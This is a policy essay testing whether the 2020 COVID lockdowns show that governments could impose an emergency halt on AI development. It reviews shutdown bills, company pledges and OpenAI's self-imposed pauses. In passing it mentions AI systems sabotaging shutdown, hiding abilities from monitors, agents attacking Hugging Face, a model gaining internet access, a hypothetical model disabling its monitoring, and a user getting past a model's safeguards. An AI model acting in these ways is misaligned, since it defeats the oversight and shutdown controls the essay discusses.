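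This practice is in tension with the president's executive order of 2 June, which said that nothing in its section on advanced models authorised mandatory licensing. The order called for a voluntary framework for such models. Officials reportedly finished it in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

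### Proposals in California and Congress

Several proposals would give officials an explicit power to stop AI systems. None of them is law.

On 18 November 2026 California's government recommended that companies be ready to shut down their own models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under the recommendations, the state would also set safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not define an emergency, name the official who would declare one or limit how long a shutdown could last. California's recent laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors cover the assessment of AI systems, not orders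 to stop them.

The most detailed federal text is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the power to suspend AI to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the agency that wrote the federal list of essential workers in 2020. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year.

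The secretary could act after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Someone or something had sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system had done something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system had concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
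- The system had pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires deaths or financial damage, so the secretary could act before anyone had been hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so a forecast would not be enough. The Amazon report would probably not have qualified, since it described a user getting past Fable's safeguards rather than a model acting against its developer's wishes. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, even though the attack did real damage outside the test.

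An order under the bill would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down, but the listed actions do not cover training. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would make it possible to restart the model later. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with the $1,000 a day that Tesla risked in 2020.

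The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to reply, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These short deadlines apply only to the company's appeal. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for ending one, and it provides no compensation.

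Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three further proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill requiring large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version adds the blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect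 for 18 months, so they would be of little use in an emergency before then.

A fifth federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is broader than an emergency power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to Reason, it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that the bill treats as precursors.

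### China's emergency system

China deals with AI through its general emergency system. In February 2025 the government published a revised national emergency response plan that covers AI safety alongside risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The country's Emergency Response Law lets authorities suspend business activities that might make an emergency worse. This power is much broader than any of the American proposals, but it leaves officials to decide when an AI system would have to stop and what would allow it to restart.

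Chinese regulators can also act without an emergency. In 2025 they removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market in a campaign against misuse.

Vague rules on stopping AI are common elsewhere too. Perez examined forty laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when a system could resume.

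### What the companies say they want

The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly supported some government control over the pace of development. Days before the June directive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government should be able to block a model's release if outside assessment found the risks unacceptable, and asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on checkpoints as AI abilities grew. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

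Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he called for a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

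Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some basis. Risk assessments and outside testing cost a small developer a larger share of its income than Anthropic, and a company that helps design the tests is likely to find them easier to pass. But a compulsory wait before using the strongest models would mainly restrict the companies that have them. Sacks had also defended the June directive, so he does not object to every government restriction on AI models.

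These statements are weak evidence of how companies would react to an actual order. Before, during and after the June directive, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe models, yet it still objected when the government first used force against one. It complained about the lack of evidence and proper procedure as well as the outcome. A company facing a future order under a clear statute would have less reason to object to the procedure, but it could still dispute the facts, as Anthropic did over the jailbreak.

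### OpenAI's pause

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). No government ordered either pause, so neither was a case of government overriding business. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to continue, and its competitors were free to keep training.

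The September pause shows that a leading company can interrupt its most important work and restart it within two weeks. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet, and says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which would come from OpenAI. Export law would be a poor tool for a federal official who wanted to order a halt, because a company can train a model inside the United States without any foreign customers.

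## Does the COVID case carry over to AI? The argument tested

In June 2026 the US government made one AI company withdraw two models for 19 days, and OpenAI has twice paused some of its own training. People who cite the lockdowns have something much larger in mind: an order that would stop a whole industry even if its leading firms objected. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In 2020 governments halted profitable activity against the wishes of business.
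2. Four conditions made this possible: visible deaths, existing legal powers, a promise that the closures were temporary, and compensation.
3. An AI emergency would meet those conditions, or governments could arrange for it to.
4. No other difference between the two cases defeats the comparison.
5. Therefore governments could impose an emergency AI suspension.

The conclusion is about what governments could do, and someone can accept it while thinking a suspension would be a terrible idea. If a premise is false, the lockdowns are poor evidence for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, because a government might manage a suspension in a way that doesn't depend on what happened in 2020. The June directive, for instance, was not prompted by deaths.

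### A model or a warning

One writer on an internet forum about AI risk proposed halting progress towards human-level AI, by analogy with the lockdowns. The writer reasoned that countries could not test widely in early 2020, so nobody knew who had the virus and the safest course was to keep everyone apart. Once tests and contact tracing were available, only people who had met an infected person needed to isolate. The writer argued that AI is still at the earlier stage, because developers cannot reliably tell a dangerous system from a safe one. The writer accepted that a halt might cost more than the lockdowns did, but thought that preventing human extinction would also bring a greater benefit.

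This is mainly an argument that a halt would be justified, though it also suggests when one should end. The history only partly supports it. South Korea tested early and never imposed a national lockdown. England had far more testing by the autumn of 2020 than in the spring, but still locked down twice more.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite lesson. They call the pandemic "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid" and compare it with two crises that they think governments handled better. In the 2008 financial crisis, every major economy was suffering at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks already had the authority to act. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within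 a day, and technical experts in companies and a new British agency dealt with it largely through informal contacts. During the pandemic, governments blamed one another for the virus, expert advice became a matter of party loyalty, and countries competed for vaccines.

The two readings can both be right because they address different questions. Chatham House considers whether a crisis leaves lasting international rules, and the pandemic left few. The argument from the lockdowns is about whether a national government can shut firms quickly, and most governments did so within the same two weeks of March 2020 without any agreement among them. How reassuring that is depends on whether one country can achieve anything by halting AI alone.

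### Did governments halt business against its will?

Governments overrode business opposition in some cases. Italy kept factories shut for six weeks over the objections of its main industrial lobby, and a California county kept Tesla's car plant closed for seven weeks. But many other closures affected firms whose customers had already stopped coming.

A sceptic could object that none of these firms resembled a leading AI company. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) put Anthropic's value at more than $900 billion and noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a high valuation is only one source of influence. Italian manufacturers employed millions in every region of the north, whereas an AI developer employs thousands in a few cities and so has fewer voters to mobilise. A company about to sell shares also has reason to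 avoid a long fight with its own government, and Anthropic obeyed the June directive within hours.

The firms might also consent. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that Anthropic has argued for mechanisms, agreed in advance, to slow or halt development when systems pass certain levels of ability. A suspension on those terms would resemble the first American order against cruise ships, which backed a pause the industry had already announced. Companies would probably accept a suspension more easily if it also bound their competitors. The 2020 precedents matter most for a company that believes it is ahead or denies the danger.

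The first premise is therefore true only of a few well-organised industries, for a matter of weeks. These cases show that a government can override business opposition, but they were not typical of 2020.

### Did the four conditions make it possible?

Each condition has exceptions. New Zealand locked down before anyone there had died, Japan relied on requests, Italy closed its restaurants before announcing its main relief package, and British ministers promised only a review after three weeks. The conditions seem to have mattered at different times. Deaths somewhere in the world and a legal power got the closures started, while relief money and a believable end affected how long firms and the public put up with them. A two-week AI suspension might need only the first two conditions.

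The list also leaves out two things that helped governments. They were copying their neighbours, which made each closure look normal, and business was divided because grocers gained the trade that restaurants lost. The first government to halt AI would have no neighbour to copy. It might still find the industry divided, since competitors can pick up the customers of a company that has to withdraw its models. A halt that applied to every developer at once would be fairer, but the government would lose the advantage of a divided industry.

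The second premise survives in a weaker form, in which the four conditions helped but did not by themselves produce the closures.

### Would people see the harm and blame AI?

Not every AI emergency would be as visible as the pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues follow a 2025 international scientific report in sorting possible AI crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure. A pathogen made with an AI model's help could fill hospitals as COVID-19 did, and an autonomous weapon that struck the wrong target would also produce terrible pictures. A freeze in financial markets would produce no such pictures, although everyone would notice the losses.

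One example of a systemic crisis is a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers, which could disrupt banks, hospitals and food distribution. The harm would come from AI systems having stopped, so an order to switch off more of them would make it worse. A suspension therefore suits only some AI emergencies.

It would be harder to agree on the cause than in 2020. People disputed where the coronavirus came from, and Chatham House thinks this damaged cooperation between countries. But laboratories could test patients for the virus, and few people in March 2020 doubted that it was filling the hospital wards in Bergamo. No test can show whether an attacker needed an AI model. Police might find the attacker's conversations with one, but the developer could answer that a competitor's model would have given the same help. Anthropic made much the same argument in June about the software flaws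 its model had found.

Investigators also need time. WannaCry spread within a day, but the British media knew little about its source while hospitals were cancelling appointments, and nobody formally attributed it to a group linked to North Korea until later. Chatham House recommends that allied governments investigate together and announce a joint finding. That would help to establish which system the attackers had used, but it would help less in deciding whether the system made a decisive difference, which is partly a matter of judgement.

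### Would officials have the power?

No American statute gives an official a general power to suspend AI systems. In April 2026, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* criticized lawmakers for not even proposing a law for when a crisis hits. Members of Congress have since introduced such bills, but none has passed.

Several legal critics nevertheless think the government can already do too much. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a chapter by two law professors, who write that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will". One law they discuss, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat restrict dealings with foreigners. The act would fit an attack from abroad better than a dangerous training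 run in California. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, similarly complains that few clear limits apply to the government's power to punish AI companies.

Both complaints can be true, because vague powers are effective against a company that would rather negotiate but may fail against one that sues. An AI company might also do better in court than closed businesses did in 2020, because it could argue that an order restricts speech as well as trade. Londono already describes the government's sanctions as a threat to protected expression.

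Such a defence has some precedent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations undid those restrictions. The speech argument seems strongest for publishing a model's weights or answering customers' questions, and is weaker for a training run, which has not yet communicated anything.

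Judges may also be less willing to defer to the government in an emergency than they were in April 2020. Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, reports a speech in which US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to a situation where "everything is an emergency". One speech does not show how a court would rule, and judges might defer as readily as they did in 2020 if thousands of people had just died.

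Legislators could create the missing power in advance. Chatham House proposes contingency powers that would take effect automatically under preset conditions and let officials temporarily restrict AI systems. Judges and publicity rules would guard against misuse. Parliament also created England's lockdown power in advance, after an earlier epidemic and long before COVID. Since 2020, however, American states have reduced their governors' powers in emergencies of any kind.

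### What would end the halt?

Ministers deciding when to reopen shops could track infections, hospital admissions and vaccinations. When to end an AI suspension depends on what went wrong. The June halt was over a narrow fault, and a new filter was enough to end the halt.

A halt over a deeper fault could last much longer. If the danger were that models hide their intentions, no filter would solve it, and researchers could not say when they would have an answer. The forum writer's condition, a test that separates dangerous systems from safe ones, would be hard to check because researchers would first have to agree that the test worked on a system that might be trying to pass it. The British government's demand in April 2020 that there be no risk of a second peak was similarly vague.

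Some people in the same online debates fear that an AI halt would never end. One drew a comparison with nuclear power and argued that an agency whose whole purpose is to hold back a technology has no reason to release it. Another estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date. Others wanted officials to decide, before a pause began, the conditions for lifting or extending it.

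The lockdowns offer only limited reassurance on this point. They ended, but millions of people wanted them to, including owners, workers and the finance ministers who were paying the wages. Most people would barely notice a halt in AI training, which would make it easy to impose. But far fewer people would press for its end, so it could also be easy to leave in place. A sunset clause would help only a little if officials could renew the halt as easily as English ministers renewed their restrictions.

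### Who would be paid?

Most of the government support for business in 2020 went on wages or on keeping small firms solvent. An AI developer's largest costs are chips, electricity and data centres, many of them fixed by long contracts. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a month on wages and $2 billion a month on computing it cannot cancel. A scheme like British furlough, which paid 80 per cent of wages, would cover $160 million of the $2.2 billion, or about 7 per cent.

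Investors would bear the rest of the cost, as eventually would the lenders and landlords behind the data centres. Protecting them would be closer to the bank rescues of 2008, which Chatham House describes as a mix of emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. Voters might accept that if the banks were at risk. They would be much less likely to support payments to the shareholders of one of the world's most valuable companies, especially if its product had just helped to kill people, whereas restaurant owners in 2020 could say they had done nothing wrong.

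If an order stopped only training, developers would keep selling their existing models and would have a weak claim to public money. An order that cut off access would shift much of the loss to the firms that use AI. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's warning that the June directive was the first time a government had blocked a model customers were already using, and probably would not be the last. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is never good to have only one option. Users can switch to another model when a government halts one company, but not when it suspends every comparable model at once.

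To compensate users, the government would also have to decide how much each had lost, from a law firm to a hospital. The United States could not do this in time even for small businesses in 2020. This condition therefore carries over badly to AI, though it may matter little if the halt is brief.

### Differences that would make a halt easier

An AI suspension would need far fewer police than a lockdown, since halting the most advanced training would involve only a handful of companies and their large data centres. It would also burden the public much less. One forum contributor thought that pausing AI research would remain an abstract political question for almost everyone, whereas people came to resent the lockdowns because they lived with them every day. The Italian evidence supports this, because compliance fell fastest where the rules were strictest.

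Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that enforcement would be so simple. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. Amir agrees that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. Amir also notes that within a year of the United States restricting chip sales to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was supplying a Huawei phone with chips that the controls were meant to prevent it from making.

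Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, told Axios that no other country, China included, came close to the United States in data centres or chip production. His assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. Building the most capable models probably requires scarce chips in very large, visible buildings, while copying or running a slightly older model does not. If so, the American government could enforce a short halt on building such models within its own borders, but it could not hold back the spread of the same abilities for years.

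### Differences that would make it harder

The most serious difference is rivalry between states. New Zealand could protect its people by closing its border, whatever other governments did, but a closed border would not protect a country from a dangerous AI system built elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its companies' model weights and training. Amir thinks that arms control offers the right rules for AI but no way to enforce them.

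Italian exporters made a smaller version of this argument in 2020, warning that foreign competitors would take their contracts, but the government closed them anyway. Ministers would worry far more about losing a military advantage than losing orders for machine parts.

How much the rivalry with China matters depends on the length of the halt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind. If both countries otherwise advance at the same speed, a two-month American halt would reduce the lead to four months, and a halt of more than six months would eliminate it. This estimate is crude, because the lead changes and Chinese companies learn partly from American models. Still, it suggests that rivalry is a much weaker objection to an emergency suspension than to a pause of several years. One forum contributor made the same point, and added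 that Washington could stop its own companies first, negotiate with Beijing afterwards, and threaten to resume if the talks failed.

Governments also rely on AI themselves, so they would probably exempt the uses they need, as they exempted essential activities from lockdown in 2020. Some forum writers expect a pause that leaves the most advanced systems to the intelligence agencies. The list of trusted partners who regained access in June already resembled a list of essential businesses. Repair work needs an exemption too. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreigners could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. But every exemption for military work would give a rival state more reason to doubt that the halt was real.

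The capital invested in AI gives developers structural power. Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reasons to settle with Anthropic quickly, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American industry. Governments imposed lockdowns in 2020 despite large business losses, but part of those losses would have occurred without any order because customers were afraid of the virus. Customers would still want to buy from a suspended AI company, so the government's order would cause nearly all of the loss.

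Officials would also have trouble showing that the halt had worked. During the lockdowns, ministers could show the public a graph of falling cases. After an AI halt, a month without a second attack would prove little, since such attacks are rare anyway. Safety test results could replace the graph if outsiders ran the tests, but test scores are much less persuasive to most people than emptying hospitals.

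Finally, many people remember the lockdowns with anger. Writing for the Brownstone Institute, which campaigns against pandemic restrictions, Bate argues in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* that the pandemic made it reasonable to distrust any emergency control of AI. In Bate's account, officials relied on worst-case models, treated dissent as immoral, and rarely gave up powers they had claimed in the name of safety. New Humanist's *He Who Fights Monsters and AI* similarly warns that frightened democracies may suspend freedoms.

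The record contradicts part of this, since governments did lift the closures and many American governors ended up with less emergency power than they had before. Bate is more persuasive about mistakes, because officials who have closed an industry have little to gain by admitting that the closure was unnecessary. Neither essay measures how many people would carry their resentment of lockdowns over to AI. American polls by Rethink Priorities, YouGov and the Sentience Institute found that between 51 and 61 per cent of respondents support some kind of pause in AI development, but answers to a general question are a poor guide to how people would react to a real pause.

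Forum writers disagree about what the lockdowns imply for when to pause AI. Some want to pause soon because they think governments find it easier to do something a second time. Others reply that this depends on whether people thought the first attempt was fair and effective, and cite the lockdowns as a warning. The evidence from 2020 supports both views. England's second lockdown was easier to organise because ministers could extend an existing furlough scheme, but public support was lower and legislators in other countries had begun to take powers away. An early halt to AI that looked pointless could make it harder to impose a necessary one later.

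The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for a short suspension of a few American companies, but it fails for a long one unless China and the United States can each check that the other has stopped.

### An attack that kills thousands

Whether the COVID case carries over to AI depends on the emergency. In one hypothetical emergency, terrorists use a commercial AI model to help them make a pathogen, several thousand people die within a month, and police recover the terrorists' conversations with the model. In another, nobody has been hurt, but a developer finds that an unreleased model has disabled its own monitoring during tests, and outside experts repeat the result.

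| | Attack with thousands of deaths | Laboratory evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | As visible as COVID-19 | None |
| Link to AI | Open to dispute, even with the conversations | Clear, if outsiders can repeat the test |
| Legal power in the United States | Broad national security laws, untested for this purpose | The same laws, with a weaker claim to an emergency |
| End condition | Safeguards that block this kind of help | The model passes the test it failed |
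| Who loses money | The developer and everyone who uses its model | Mainly the developer |

After the attack, a president or prime minister would be under enormous pressure to act, and if a company resisted, most of its customers would oppose it. Some order against the model the terrorists used seems very likely. The June directive shows that officials can issue such an order in an afternoon, and the company might turn the model off before receiving one.

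A suspension of the whole industry is less certain, partly because a halt in training, which the public could easily live with, would not affect the existing model that the terrorists used. Cutting off access to that model and equally capable ones would address the harm, but it would also disrupt the many firms that depend on them. If the terrorists had run a published model on their own computers, neither order would stop the next group from doing the same.

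Officials would also have other measures. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They recommend that laboratories that sell synthetic DNA screen orders and that governments track access to dangerous materials. These precautions would work whether or not an attacker had used AI. However, they take time to set up, and after thousands of deaths a government will want to be seen acting the same week.

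### Alarming evidence from a laboratory

No government imposed a lockdown until the virus had killed people somewhere, so the lockdowns are not a precedent for acting on laboratory evidence alone. AI test results are also harder for the public to judge than the Imperial College forecast, which readers could roughly check with simple arithmetic. Few people can judge what it means when a model disables its monitoring.

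Critics would contest any order. After a loss of control during AI testing in the summer of 2026, the Cato Institute (2026) argued that developers should use the incident to improve their test environments, and that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said of the flaws behind the June directive that software vulnerabilities are "not a national security crisis", and asked whether the government now had a kill switch for every one that surfaced. Kapoor and Narayanan would call such an order extraordinary, their term for measures that act on harms not yet shown, burden people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures, but want a stronger justification for each of these features present. The lockdowns had at least two of them, which did not stop governments but helps to explain the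 later backlash.

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that growing fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. The worry is fair when officials have only a general fear. But emergency law does not always require them to wait for damage. Pennsylvania's governor, for example, declared an emergency over two presumed cases of COVID-19. As grounds for an emergency declaration, a repeatable test on a particular AI model falls somewhere between a general fear and those two presumed cases, and legislators have not yet said whether it is enough.

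China has the same gap. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a national system with four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. It reports that the authorities were extending the system to advanced AI but were still developing concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning, the phases where laboratory evidence belongs. It suggests borrowing from the safety policies of AI companies, which test models before release and tie each dangerous ability to a planned response.

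In other respects, a halt would be easier in this case than after an attack. The model has no customers yet, so nobody outside the company would lose a service and few people would expect compensation. The failed test also provides a more precise condition for ending the halt than anything ministers had in 2020. A government could reasonably hope to hold back that one model for a few weeks, perhaps with the developer's agreement. Stopping every competitor's training because of one company's test would be a far larger step, and the lockdowns give little reason to think a government would take it before anyone had died.
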